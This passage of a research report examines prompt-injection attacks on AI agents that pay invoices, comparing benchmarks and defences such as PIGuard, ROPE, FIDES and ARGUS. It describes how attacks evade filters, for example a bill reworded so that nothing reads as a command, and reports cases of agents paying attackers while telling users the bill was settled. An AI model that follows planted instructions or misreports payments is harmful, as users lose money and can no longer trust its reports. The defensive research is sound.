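| DataFilter | A language model removes planted instructions | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Progent | Limits tool calls by rules based on the request | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans from the request and checks each step | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% |

PIGuard's attack success rate rose the most, from 0% to 28.0%. In the banking tasks alone, adaptive attacks on it succeeded 56.3% of the time, not far below the 67.4% with no defence. Progent did well here and reduced clean utility only slightly. But on AgentDyn's longer tasks, it cut GPT-4o-mini's clean utility from 46.7% to 6.7%, so its success on short tasks may not carry over to more complicated work.

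In several rows the adaptive attack did worse than the static one. Ma and colleagues required every final text to be new, so the program couldn't reuse the static wording even when that worked better. A real attacker could use whichever attack did more damage.

Attack success also depends heavily on the model. With no defence, the static attack succeeded in 0.3% of cases on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, so a filter that did nothing would still appear to stop nearly every attack there. Adaptive attacks got past PIGuard in 0.8% of cases on Claude Haiku 4.5, 5.1% on GPT-5.4-mini and 10.5% on DeepSeek-v4-Flash. On the larger DeepSeek-v4-Pro, the rate was 8.2%, and PIGuard cut clean utility from 89.5% to 54.4%.

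### A bill that contains no instructions

Ma and colleagues describe in detail two runs of the bill-paying task with PIGuard in place. In the static version, the planted text was openly addressed to the AI. PIGuard scored each sentence separately and removed nearly all of the text, leaving the agent with a harmless fragment and no bill to pay.

The adaptive version looked like an ordinary bill. It listed a small fee, the attacker's account as the payee and a notice that the payment details had changed. None of its sentences read as a command, so PIGuard let the whole text through. The agent paid the attacker and told the user it had settled the bill.

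This bill closely resembles a manipulated document, and a company that reconciled its invoices could catch it in two ways. The attacker's account wouldn't appear in the supplier master file, and there would be no purchase order for the fee. Both checks use the values on the bill, so better wording wouldn't help the attacker. But the purchase order check would be useless if the company paid small fees without an order.

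### How much the user leaves to the document

Ma and colleagues also sorted the AgentDojo tasks by how much the user's request leaves to outside content. The figures below are for GPT-4o-mini.

| What the user specifies | Example | Attack cases | Static attack, no defence | Adaptive attack, PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The action and all its values | Change my address to the one given here | 127 | 43.3% | 17.3% |
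| The action, but not every value | Pay the bill in this file | 238 | 63.9% | 31.1% |
| Neither | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | 24 | 87.5% | 54.2% |

The 87.5% comes from only four user tasks, combined with different attacks to make 24 cases. The mix of tasks also explains part of the difference between the first two groups. Of the 127 fully specified cases, 91 are travel tasks, and the static attack succeeded less often in travel overall (43.6%) than in banking (63.9%) or Slack (71.4%). If the attack had succeeded at the average rate for each area regardless of what the user specified, the rates for the first two groups would still have been about 49% and 63%. So how much the user leaves to the document seems to matter, but less than the raw figures suggest.

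In AgentDyn, which provides more cases, the static attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence succeeded in 23.6% of fully specified cases, 58.0% of those with a value left open and 73.7% of those with the action left open. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, it succeeded more often when a value was left open (68.3%) than when the action was (57.0%), and least often when the task was fully specified (20.6%).

Paying an invoice normally belongs in the middle group, because the agent reads the amount and the payee from the document. If the payment tool takes the account from the master file and the maximum amount from the purchase order, much less of the payment depends on the invoice. An agent told to "deal with whatever is in the accounts payable mailbox" is closer to the riskiest group.

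### Injection rates for current models

GPT-4o-mini is not representative of the models companies can buy today. Anthropic now tests its models on an indirect-injection benchmark that it developed with the security company Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating a computer through its screen. TechFeed, a Japanese technology news site, reported in August 2026 that single attempts succeeded 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, and that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Anthropic describes the newer Mythos 5.1, in that model's system card (a report on its tests), as the company's most robust model yet on the external benchmark for indirect injection.

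The number of attempts matters because anyone can keep sending invoices to an accounts payable mailbox. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

Gray Swan's earlier tests of Claude Opus 4.5, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, found that a single very strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that the model resists some attacks however often the attacker tries, while others become more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. These figures come from an older benchmark, so they can't be compared directly with those for Opus 5.

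Attack success rates also vary with how a company deploys the model. VentureBeat reported figures from Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 working as a browser agent, which reads and clicks on web pages. Attacks succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. A buyer who knows only the model's name can't tell which rate applies to their system.

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when attackers typed directly into the chat, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). An instruction planted in an invoice would count as outside content.

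### Switching the action or changing a value

An overall success rate combines attacks that reconciliation can catch with attacks that it can't, and surveys don't always separate them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 papers on attacks in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* and grouped them mainly by how the attacker produces the text. Thirty of the papers dealt with attacks on integrity, such as hijacking the agent's goal, and only four with stealing data. They also criticised benchmarks for neglecting tasks in which the agent is supposed to rely on outside content. Defences that ignore the document score too well on such benchmarks, because tasks such as paying an invoice require the agent to use it.

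*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) includes the distinction between actions and values as one of nine dimensions in its taxonomy. In its example, a user asks an agent to summarise an unpaid invoice. A planted instruction to pay the invoice adds an action, while one to report the total as $50 instead of $500 changes only a value. The same text can fall into different categories depending on the user's request. If the user had asked the agent to pay the invoice, the payment wouldn't be an extra action.

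Chang and colleagues warn that checking the names and order of an agent's tool calls is not enough, because an expected payment can still go to the wrong account. Matching documents against trusted records can catch the wrong account, but it misses any action outside the payment.

The researchers also rewrote 40 AgentDojo attacks so that each stayed on the user's topic, changed only content and took effect only under a stated condition. GPT-5.6-Luna, a recent OpenAI model, had resisted all 40 originals without any added defence, but 7 of the rewritten attacks (17.5%) succeeded against it. Because the researchers changed three properties at once, the experiment doesn't show how much of the rise came from attacking values instead of actions.

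In *On Task, Off Track*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly on seven models. They compared ordinary attacks, such as telling a banking agent to change the user's password, with "near-target" attacks that stay close to the user's task. For example, when the user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50, one near-target attack schedules it for a day later, which the researchers count as incorrect. Another raises the amount to 51, which they count as harmful.

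The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on the AgentDojo tasks.

| Model | Ordinary attack | Near-target, incorrect | Near-target, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |

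On AgentDyn, Opus 5 resisted every ordinary attack but gave in to 16.5% of the incorrect near-target attacks. Current models therefore seem much better at resisting instructions to abandon a task than instructions to do it slightly wrong. This is encouraging for reconciliation, because the remaining weakness is more often in the values, where a buyer's records can help. But some changes are small enough to pass a tolerance check. An increase from 50 to 51 is exactly 2%, the same as the $51 price that passed a 2% tolerance on the order for 100 parts.

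The comparison has some limitations. A payment one day late counts as a successful attack in the "incorrect" column, though it might cost a company nothing. The two kinds of attack also had different success tests. For ordinary attacks, code checked the state of the simulated environment. For most near-target attacks, it checked whether the agent had called the right tool with the attacker's values. Gong and colleagues turned the models' reasoning off or set it low, and added no outside defences. The model that wrote the near-target attacks also had the user's request and the correct answer. A stranger emailing invoices wouldn't see the request, but could easily guess that the agent's job is to pay invoices.

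### What a simulated bank leaves out

AgentDojo's banking agent is a personal assistant that pays one person's bills. It has no purchase orders, goods receipts or supplier master file, and no clerk to resolve exceptions. The 28.0% success rate against PIGuard therefore measures how often an attack gets past the filter and the model, but not how many of those attacks a company would then stop by matching documents against its records.

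The experiments also remove some of the caution that an agent might show at work. Li and colleagues told agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents had often stopped to ask and this lowered their scores. In a finance department, asking for confirmation could prevent a loss.

Attack success rates are a poor measure of how much money a company would lose. AgentDojo's code counts an attack as successful whether the attacker receives a cent or the company's whole balance. The rates also cover only runs that contain an attack, so a company would need to know how many of its invoices are malicious before it could estimate its losses. Real attackers may also learn more slowly than AutoDojo's attacker, which finds out immediately which texts worked, because a thief who sends a false invoice may have to wait weeks for the payment date.

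The most important gap for this subject is the lack of tests on false data. In AgentDojo, AgentDyn and the near-target tests, the attacker adds text to a document, and in Gong and colleagues' benchmark the attacker can't alter the original values. None of these benchmarks measures how often agents fall for the simplest invoice fraud, in which only the account number is wrong. An agent with no record to check the number against has no reason to refuse such an invoice, so it would probably pay it about as often as it pays an honest one.

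## Experiments on checking payment details against trusted records

Ordinary software can catch a false account number if it can compare the number with a source that the attacker couldn't have written. In *ROPE* (August 2026), Ma, Xiao and colleagues tested a defence based on this idea, called Routed Origin Policy Enforcement. The defence appears to be the closest counterpart to reconciliation that anyone has tried on agents under attack.

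When an agent tries to send money, ROPE checks whether the payee's account number occurs in an accepted source, such as the user's own request. Unlike a three-way match, it doesn't check whether quantities and prices agree. In every test environment with a payment tool, the researchers' list of values to check includes the recipient but not the amount. For the $5,000 invoice, ROPE could therefore stop a payment to the changed bank account, which the three-way match misses, but it would let through the overcharge at $55 a part, which the match stops.

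### Three kinds of accepted source

Ma and colleagues require two things of a source. The attacker must be unable to forge it, and the user must have chosen to rely on it. A cryptographically signed advertisement is impossible to forge, but the user never asked for it, so it doesn't qualify. The researchers accept three kinds of source, which they call trust anchors:

- the user's request, together with identity details that the platform keeps for the user (T1)
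- authenticated sources that the user named in the request, such as emails from a sender whose address the mail system has verified (T2)
- the user's own protected records, such as a log of past orders or payments (T3)

A record counts as protected only if it accepts writes solely from the user's own authenticated actions, nothing the agent reads can trigger such a write, and every value written to it has passed an origin check.

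ROPE treats everything else as untrusted. A file or web page arrives as one block, and anyone may have written part of it, so ROPE rejects the whole block unless the platform can trace it to an authenticated source. This applies even when the user told the agent to read that file. Records can also be partly untrusted. In an order history, ROPE accepts the order numbers, which the platform generated, but not the product descriptions, which the seller wrote. A company's purchasing system could contain the same mixture, since clerks often paste in a supplier's descriptions.

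The user's request and the protected records fit the definition of a trusted record, because the sender of an invoice can't write to either. But if a clerk copies the account number from the invoice into the request, ROPE compares the invoice with itself. The authenticated email does not fit the definition, because the supplier writes it. If an employee tells the agent to pay according to the supplier's latest email, ROPE can accept an account number from that email. Authentication stops a stranger who imitates the supplier, but not a thief who has taken over the supplier's mailbox. The experiments don't cover that thief, because the researchers assume that attackers can't forge an authenticated identity.

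### A rule for each value

The first step in setting up ROPE is to list every tool that can change something outside the agent, for example by sending money or deleting a file. The list includes each tool's sensitive parameters, the values that could cause harm if an attacker chose them. For the experiments, Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the lists from the tools' descriptions, and the researchers reviewed them, then left them unchanged. Each sensitive parameter has a default rule.

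| Rule | Values it accepts | Example from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPT | Values in the user's request | A new password |
| SOURCED | Values in the request or in content from a named, authenticated source | The recipient of a payment |
| RECORD | Values in the request or in the user's protected records | The order to refund |
| CONST or ONEOF | Only the value or values fixed in advance from the request | A colleague's address |
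| EXPLICIT | None, unless the request names the target | The repository to delete |
| DEST | Any file path outside protected system folders, or one the request names | Where to save a download |
| FREE | Anything | The wording of an email |

Some requests leave more details for the agent to fill in than others, so the same rules don't suit every task. *APEX* (2026) gives the example of an agent asked to pay Alice without being told her account number. The agent has to look the number up, so a payment the user authorised still depends on outside content.

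ROPE handles this with a router, a language model that reads the request before the agent starts and adjusts the rules for that task. The router never reads documents, so instructions planted in them can't influence it. It may read account information that attackers can't write to, including the user's contact directory. If the user asks the agent to email Alice, the router can find her address in the directory and allow email only to that address. A supplier master file could serve the same purpose in accounts payable. An employee would name the supplier, and the router would allow payment only to the account stored for that supplier.

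### The exact-match check

When the agent calls a tool that can change something, ordinary code checks every sensitive value before the call goes through. For the three rules that depend on a value's source (PROMPT, SOURCED and RECORD), let A(m) be the kinds of source that rule m accepts. For example, A(RECORD) = {T1, T3}. Let C_t(a) be all the text that counts as coming from source a at step t. The values that the rule admits are then

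Adm_t(m) = { v : v occurs whole in some text c in C_t(a), for some a in A(m) }

A value occurs whole if the characters on either side of it don't make it part of a longer value. The account number 4417 doesn't occur whole in 44170, nor does evil.com in notevil.com. If any sensitive value is outside the permitted set, the code blocks the call. Tools that only read information always run.

This check doesn't use a language model, so an attacker has no model to manipulate. The code sorts incoming text by the tool that produced it and the identity the platform attached to it, without interpreting the text. However, the check requires exact matches, so a company would have to standardise its formats first. Otherwise, an account number written with spaces wouldn't match the same number without them.

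ROPE's RECORD rule is also looser than reconciliation, which compares the account on a supplier's invoice with the account stored for that supplier. The rule only requires the number to appear somewhere in the protected records, so any other supplier's account in those records would also pass. Fixing the payee in advance with CONST would avoid this.

### What the researchers proved

Ma and colleagues prove two results about the check, and between them the proofs rely on three assumptions:

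- A1, origin integrity: the platform's identity labels are truthful, and the text it marks as the user's own data really is.
- A2, record integrity: whenever the code checks a call, the protected records contain only values from trusted origins.
- A3, complete enumeration: the list made during setup includes every tool that can change something and every parameter that could carry harm.

The main result, origin soundness, concerns any parameter with a PROMPT, SOURCED or RECORD rule. If ROPE admits value v under rule m at step t, then

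v occurs whole in some c in C_t(a), where a is in A(m) and A(m) ⊆ {T1, T2, T3}

The code blocks any value that occurs only in text an attacker could write. The proof follows from the design. A3 ensures that the code checks the parameter, the check requires a match, and A1 and A2 ensure that the matching text comes from its apparent source. The proof does not depend on the agent's behaviour, so the result holds even if the agent obeys every instruction it reads.

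The other result, paraphrase invariance, needs only A1. Take two runs with the same request and environment that differ only in the wording of untrusted text, and suppose the agent proposes the same value v in both. Then

v is in Adm_t(m) in one run if and only if it is in Adm_t(m) in the other

Untrusted text never reaches the router or the sets C_t(a), so changing the text can't change the decision. No filter that judges wording can guarantee this, which is why attackers could get past PIGuard by rewriting their texts. But different wording can still change what the agent tries to do, including which value it proposes.

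Neither result shows that a payment is correct. An attacker might get the agent to pay the wrong approved supplier, or to pay the right one again. Dongol found the same gap in lists of permitted payees. APEX criticises provenance defences more broadly, because someone or something has to infer how much authority each argument of a tool call deserves. In ROPE, the setup list and the router do this, and the proofs don't cover a mistake in either. The researchers explain that an origin check is a poor fit for the payment amount, for example, because the agent may calculate a number that doesn't occur in any source.

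### Keeping the records clean

A2 is harder to maintain than the other assumptions because the agent can change records while it works. For example, a planted instruction could get the agent to save the attacker's bank account in the supplier master file.

Ma and colleagues address this with a lemma they call record closure. Suppose a tool writes a value into a record that the agent can later read back. Either the platform must have generated the value, or the value must have passed a rule m at least as strict as every rule m′ that may later rely on that record. In symbols, at every step,

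Adm_t(m) ⊆ Adm_t(m′)

If every write meets this condition, A2 continues to hold for as long as ROPE checks the agent's calls. The proof is by induction. The records are clean at the start, and each permitted write adds only a value that the later rule would have accepted anyway. Blocked calls never run, so they write nothing.

In the shopping tests, the rule for changing the user's stored bank account is PROMPT, so the agent can save only a number from the user's own request. The lemma implies that if payments use the RECORD rule, the agent can't be free to copy a supplier's new account number from an email into the master file. This holds even if the mail system has authenticated the sender, because SOURCED allows values that RECORD does not. An employee would have to supply the new number, which agrees with the auditors' advice to confirm changes through contact details the office already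 holds.

The lemma covers only what the agent writes through its tools. If a thief logs in to a supplier portal, or talks a clerk into changing the stored account, the record is already false when ROPE reads it. A2 is the assumption that this doesn't happen.

### Results on longer tasks

The main experiments use AgentDyn, which Li and colleagues designed so that agents must change their plans as they read. Without attacks, GPT-4o-mini completed 22 of the 60 tasks (36.7%) with ROPE, compared with 28 (46.7%) with no defence. The static attack succeeded in 2 of 560 cases (0.3%) with ROPE, compared with 49.6% with no defence.

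The table compares ROPE on GPT-4o-mini with Progent, DRIFT and PFI, a defence that hides untrusted content from the model that plans the agent's actions. The figures in the last column come from AgentDojo tasks, so they aren't directly comparable with the others.

| Defence | Clean utility | Static attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Long-horizon attack succeeds (AgentDojo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
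| None | 46.7% | 49.6% | 37.0% | 71.0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 14.6% | 12.1% | 8.7% |
| DRIFT | 18.3% | 3.2% | 7.4% | 10.7% |
| PFI | 15.0% | 3.4% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 36.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

ROPE's attack success rate was 0.2% or 0.3% on all four models tested, but its effect on clean utility varied. With GPT-4o, clean utility fell from 53.3% to 45.0%, so the agent kept 84% of its undefended performance. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell from 36.7% to 21.7%, so the agent kept 59%. The researchers ran each task once per setting, and a difference of two or three tasks out of 60 could be chance. An earlier version of the paper reported different figures for GPT-4o-mini, with 43.3% clean utility and 1.8% attack success.

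On tasks that require looking up a value, such as paying an invoice, clean utility averaged 44.2% across the four models with ROPE, 24.2% with DRIFT and 56.7% with no defence. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time with ROPE and 60.9% with no defence.

In one of these tasks, a defence caused the kind of harm it is meant to prevent. The user asked the agent to send some access keys to Alice Miller, whose address was in the inbox. PFI had hidden the addresses, so the agent made one up and sent the keys there. DRIFT blocked the agent from reading the keys. With ROPE, the router had already fixed the recipient as Alice's real address, and the agent completed the task.

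ROPE has less of an advantage on the shorter AgentDojo tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, ROPE had a clean utility of 58.9% and an attack success rate of 3.7%, compared with 62.0% and 6.7% for Progent. But in AgentDojo's banking tasks, none of the 144 attacks worked against ROPE on any of the three models tested. This is the best evidence so far that checking a payee can protect payments, but ROPE gets this result partly by refusing to pay legitimate bills. It blocks any payment whose account number appears only in a bill file, even if nobody has tampered with the file.

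### Attacks designed to get around the defence

To test ROPE against attackers who learn from failure, Ma and colleagues used AutoDojo, the program that rewrites planted text over several rounds. AutoDojo's success rate against ROPE on AgentDyn never rose above 0.2% for any of the three models tested. With DRIFT, attack success on one of those models, Qwen3-235B, rose from 7.1% to 28.5%. DRIFT uses a language model to judge the agent's actions, and that model can read the attacker's text.

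AutoDojo changes the wording of an attack but keeps the benchmark's goal. ROPE should resist this kind of attack best, since its decision on a given value doesn't depend on wording. An attacker who knew the design would more likely change the goal, for example by sending money to a different approved payee. The researchers acknowledge that such attacks are possible but say the harm is limited because the attacker can only choose among accepted values. At a company with thousands of approved suppliers, the attacker would still have many to choose from, and one of them might be dishonest.

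The long-horizon attacks come from another benchmark, AgentLAB. They spread the attacker's goal over several steps, with harmless-looking explanations in between, so that no single document looks suspicious. Without a defence, they succeeded 71.0% of the time on GPT-4o-mini. With ROPE, none of the roughly 250 cases succeeded on any of three models. Spreading an attack out changes when the agent reads the attacker's account number, but the number still comes from an untrusted source. The experiment replayed attacks that AgentLAB had already published, so none were tailored to ROPE.

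### Does the router earn its place?

A company might prefer to apply one fixed rule to every payment instead of using a router that adjusts the rules. The researchers compared ROPE with three fixed policies on GPT-4o-mini, keeping the rest of the system the same.

| Values a sensitive parameter may take | Clean utility | Static attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Only those in the user's request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
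| Those the default rules accept, with no router | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Those the router's adjusted rules accept (ROPE) | 36.7% | 0.3% |
| Any value that exists in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |

The most permissive policy still compares the value with a source, but that source can be the attacker's own document, so a forged invoice can be checked against itself. Nearly a third of the attacks succeeded under this policy. The comparison protects the user only because ROPE limits which sources it accepts.

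The router's benefit depends on using a capable model. When each of three cheaper models replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, clean utility fell to between 20.0% and 23.3%, and attack success rose to as much as 5.8%. Gemini 3 Flash relaxed 67 rules across the 60 tasks, while Opus relaxed two. When the researchers let the router tighten the default rules but never relax them, attack success fell to zero with every router. This limit lowered clean utility somewhat for the cheaper routers but not for Opus, so a company using a strong router would have little reason to leave it out.

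### The attacks that succeeded

Of about 3,400 static attacks across both benchmarks and all the models tested, 51 got past ROPE. Ma and colleagues sorted these 51 by how the harm reached its target.

| How the attack succeeded | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The agent's reply to the user contained the attacker's message | 23 |
| The agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient | 21 |
| The user had left a sensitive value entirely to untrusted content | 7 |

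All 23 attacks in the first row were meant to make the agent recommend a particular hotel. The agent only had to mention the hotel in its answer, which involved no tool call, so ROPE had nothing to check. An agent in accounts payable could mislead a clerk in the same way, by reporting that a doubtful invoice was in order.

Most of the harmful messages to permitted recipients came from a single Slack attack. In one case, the user asked the agent to summarise an article Bob had posted and send the summary to Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link, and the agent did so before sending the summary. ROPE correctly identified Alice as a recipient the user had chosen, but it had no rule for the message body because people legitimately send all kinds of text.

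In the remaining seven cases, the honest value and the attacker's value would have come from the same untrusted source, so an origin check couldn't distinguish them. The proofs don't cover the agent's replies, or parameters that have no origin rule, so none of the 51 attacks contradicts them. A three-way match would miss the same kinds of attack.

### The electricity bill that ROPE would not pay

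Of the 411 runs with no attack, 215 failed, but ROPE had blocked a call in only 96 of these. The agent also failed 100 of the other 119 tasks without any defence, so most of them were too hard for it anyway.

In 83 of the 96 runs with a blocked call, the value the agent needed existed only in content that an attacker could have written. That is one in five of all the runs without an attack. In ten more, the agent had reworded something that ROPE required to match exactly, such as the title of a calendar event. In the other three, the agent tried to log in with a username from an email, but the rule accepted only a username from the request.

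One of the blocked tasks closely resembles paying an invoice. The user asked the agent to get an electricity bill from the company's website and pay it according to the instructions on the bill. The agent entered the customer's email address on the site, downloaded the bill and tried to send 1,810 to the account printed on it. ROPE blocked the payment.

The payee's account number appeared only on the bill, which was not an accepted source. The user's request gave the company's web address but no bank details. Naming the website didn't make the bill trusted, because ROPE treats a downloaded document as a single untrusted block. ROPE would have had the same information if an attacker had replaced the account number, so it had to accept both the genuine bill and the altered one or refuse both.

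A better record might solve this, but a better model wouldn't, because there was no trusted number for it to find. If the customer had paid the company before, the account could be in the payment history, and the router could apply the RECORD rule. Businesses usually have better records than this customer, since they keep a supplier master file and pay many of the same suppliers every month. For them, refusals would mainly affect payments to new suppliers and those that had changed banks, which companies already have reason to phone before paying.

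Even with the account on record, ROPE would still not check the amount. A bill altered from 1,810 to 18,100 would pass as long as the payee was right. To catch the change, the customer would need a figure of their own, such as a meter reading, just as a company needs a purchase order and a goods receipt.

### Who has tested ROPE

The evidence for ROPE comes mostly from one circle of researchers. Ma and three co-authors of ROPE also worked on AutoDojo, the adaptive attack in these experiments. Some of the same people helped create AgentDyn, the main benchmark, and DRIFT, one of the defences that ROPE outperformed. The researchers corrected three of the benchmarks' success tests, which could count an attack as successful when ROPE had blocked it. They applied these corrections to every defence, and the changes seem justified, but they could only lower attack success rates. AgentDojo and AgentLAB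 come from other groups, so the results on those benchmarks are somewhat more independent.

Ma and colleagues have released their code, run logs and scripts for recomputing the reported figures, so others can check the arithmetic and repeat the experiments. No independent test of ROPE appears to have been published by early December 2026. The nearest separate work is *NOMOS* (2026), which turns an organisation's written policies into rules that ordinary code applies to each tool call. *NOMOS* reports tests on AgentDojo's banking tasks, but it compares its method with Progent, not ROPE.

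## Experiments on tracing each value to its source

ROPE refused to pay a genuine electricity bill because it treats the whole of a downloaded document as untrusted. Other defences try to keep the useful parts of such a document. Before they let the agent act, they check where each value came from or what evidence supports the action. They differ mainly in what they treat as trusted and in whether ordinary code or a language model decides whether to allow the action.

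### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action.

In one design, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything from outside. If a user wants today's schedule sent to a manager, the agent plans to read the calendar and then email the manager. Text planted in the calendar can't add a step, but it can change what the email says. An agent that paid invoices this way couldn't obey a planted instruction to edit the supplier master file, but an attacker could still supply the account number it pays.

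Another design suits an agent that has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and may answer only whether it is an invoice. An attacker can then use a malicious file only to have it counted as an invoice, which they could also do by submitting a real one. The accounting department would still have to check whether it owed the money.

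The dual-LLM design, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the agent into two models. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but can't call tools. For example, the quarantined model might find an account number in an invoice and store it in a variable called VAR. The privileged model can then tell the payment tool to use VAR without seeing the number.

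CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and others published in 2025, develops this idea further. The privileged model writes a short program from the user's request, and the system runs it on the untrusted data. According to *SPA* (2026), CaMeL also gives each value "capabilities" that record where it came from and who may receive it. (Hardy used the same word differently, for a reference that grants access.) Before each tool call, CaMeL checks these records against the tool's rules. A rule for payments could therefore block an account number taken from an invoice, even when the payment was part of the plan.

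### Labels that record who could have written the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, tested a Microsoft system called FIDES. Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and works out the label of anything derived from it. An integrity label can list everyone who could have written the data. If W(x) is that list for x, then the list for x and y combined is

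W(xy) = W(x) ∪ W(y)

If a payment amount were calculated from a purchase order and an invoice, the supplier would be one of its possible writers, because the supplier writes the invoice. The definition of a trusted record is similar in that it also depends on who could have written the data.

In their tests, Costa and colleagues used only two labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data became untrusted. Under the strictest rule, a consequential tool call can go ahead only if the choice of tool and all its arguments are trusted. The choice of tool becomes untrusted as soon as the model reads untrusted text. FIDES therefore hides such text in variables, much as the dual-LLM design does, and the model sees the text only if it retrieves it.

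The researchers ran FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successes with the rules on, which the researchers rejected after inspecting them. FIDES reduced task completion most in banking, where the ordinary agent completed 98.8% of tasks when there were no attacks and FIDES completed 52.5%. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and do what it says, but FIDES blocks the payment once the agent has read the file. Biba's low-water-mark policy has the same drawback.

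Labels can't check an agent's judgment. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction's description because it was untrusted. The agent decided that a large amount looked suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no rule, because amounts and dates counted as trusted. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* describes protecting an agent's judgment as the least developed part of the field, and as harder than protecting its choice of tools or the values it passes to them.

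*Trident* (2026) uses labels to prevent payments to untrusted recipients, but its payment rule accepts an untrusted amount from an invoice if the amount is under a cap. This lets the agent pay ordinary bills, but with a cap of $10,000, an invoice altered from $5,000 to $9,000 would also pass. Checking the invoice against a purchase order would catch the change because the order sets a limit for that specific purchase.

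Even a value from a trusted source can be the wrong one for the task. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Ameur, Mendes and Bouzefrane, 2026) tested 50 attacks in which the agent used a trusted value that the user had never requested. In accounts payable, this could mean paying the wrong approved supplier. A check on origin alone let all 50 through. A check modelled on CaMeL blocked all 50 but also rejected 16 of 50 legitimate tasks. The paper's own system, IntentFlow, which also takes the user's request into account, blocked every attack.

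IntentFlow's advantage disappeared in a smaller test based on AgentDojo. IntentFlow and the CaMeL-style check each blocked all 20 attacks and completed 75% of legitimate tasks. A simple list of permitted calls, modelled on Progent, blocked 19 attacks and didn't stop any legitimate task.

### A false service fee on a genuine bill

Labelling whole documents doesn't help much when one document contains both the genuine value and the attacker's. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a bill. The bill contains the real payee's account and a planted instruction to send a "service fee" to another account. Both payments use the same tool, and both account numbers get the same label because they come from the same file.

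*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, May 2026) introduces a benchmark called AgentLure for cases like this. It has 40 tasks in banking, travel, office work and Slack, each with eight kinds of attack, for a total of 320 cases. The user's request always leaves details for the agent to find, as in "pay my latest electricity bill", and the planted text fits the document around it. Four people who use agents heavily wrote the cases. Two of the researchers checked them and sent 23 back to be redesigned.

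The researchers also built a defence, ARGUS, that keeps a graph of everything the agent has read and done, with arrows showing what influenced what. It audits a payment in several steps:

1. When the agent opens a document, a language model divides the text into passages and labels each one benign or anomalous. A claim is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or if nothing benign that the agent saw earlier supports it.
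2. When the agent proposes an action that would change something, a model traces each argument back to the passages behind it.
3. If any of those passages is anomalous, a model checks whether the benign passages would support the argument by themselves.
4. A final check compares the action with limits drawn from the user's request.

The service fee passes the last check because the user did ask for a payment. But nothing the agent read earlier supports the claim that a fee is due, so ARGUS treats the passage as anomalous and blocks the fee payment. It then gives the agent a hint about what to verify. The agent can still pay the real bill, because ARGUS still treats the passages with the genuine amount and account as benign.

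Dividing up the document is essential. When the researchers made ARGUS treat each document as one benign block, the attack success rate rose from 3.8% to 25.0%, close to the 28.8% with no defence. ROPE, which makes the opposite choice, would block the false fee but could also refuse the genuine bill.

Liang, Hu and colleagues, in *SIEVE*, tried to avoid sending every action to a language model. Before the agent starts, a model turns the user's request into a graph of expected steps. For each value in a step, the graph states where the value should come from. Ordinary code then works out what the value ought to be:

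- c, if the user's request fixes the value at c
- the contents of field k in the output of step u, if the graph names that field
- unknown, if the value is somewhere in free text

If the action fits exactly one expected step and all its values match, it goes ahead. Anything else goes to a language model for a decision.

For the bill with the false fee, the graph would contain a step for reading the bill and a step for paying it. If the software returns the bill as separate fields, including one for the payee's account, code can approve the genuine payment. When the agent then tries to pay the fee, no payment step remains, so the attempt goes to the model for a decision. If the agent tries to pay the fee first, the account doesn't match the payee field, so that attempt also goes to the model. But if the bill is plain text, code can't identify which account belongs to the payee, so both payments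 go to the model.

SIEVE then computes a score from four numbers between 0 and 1:

score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source + 0.1 × (1 − risk)

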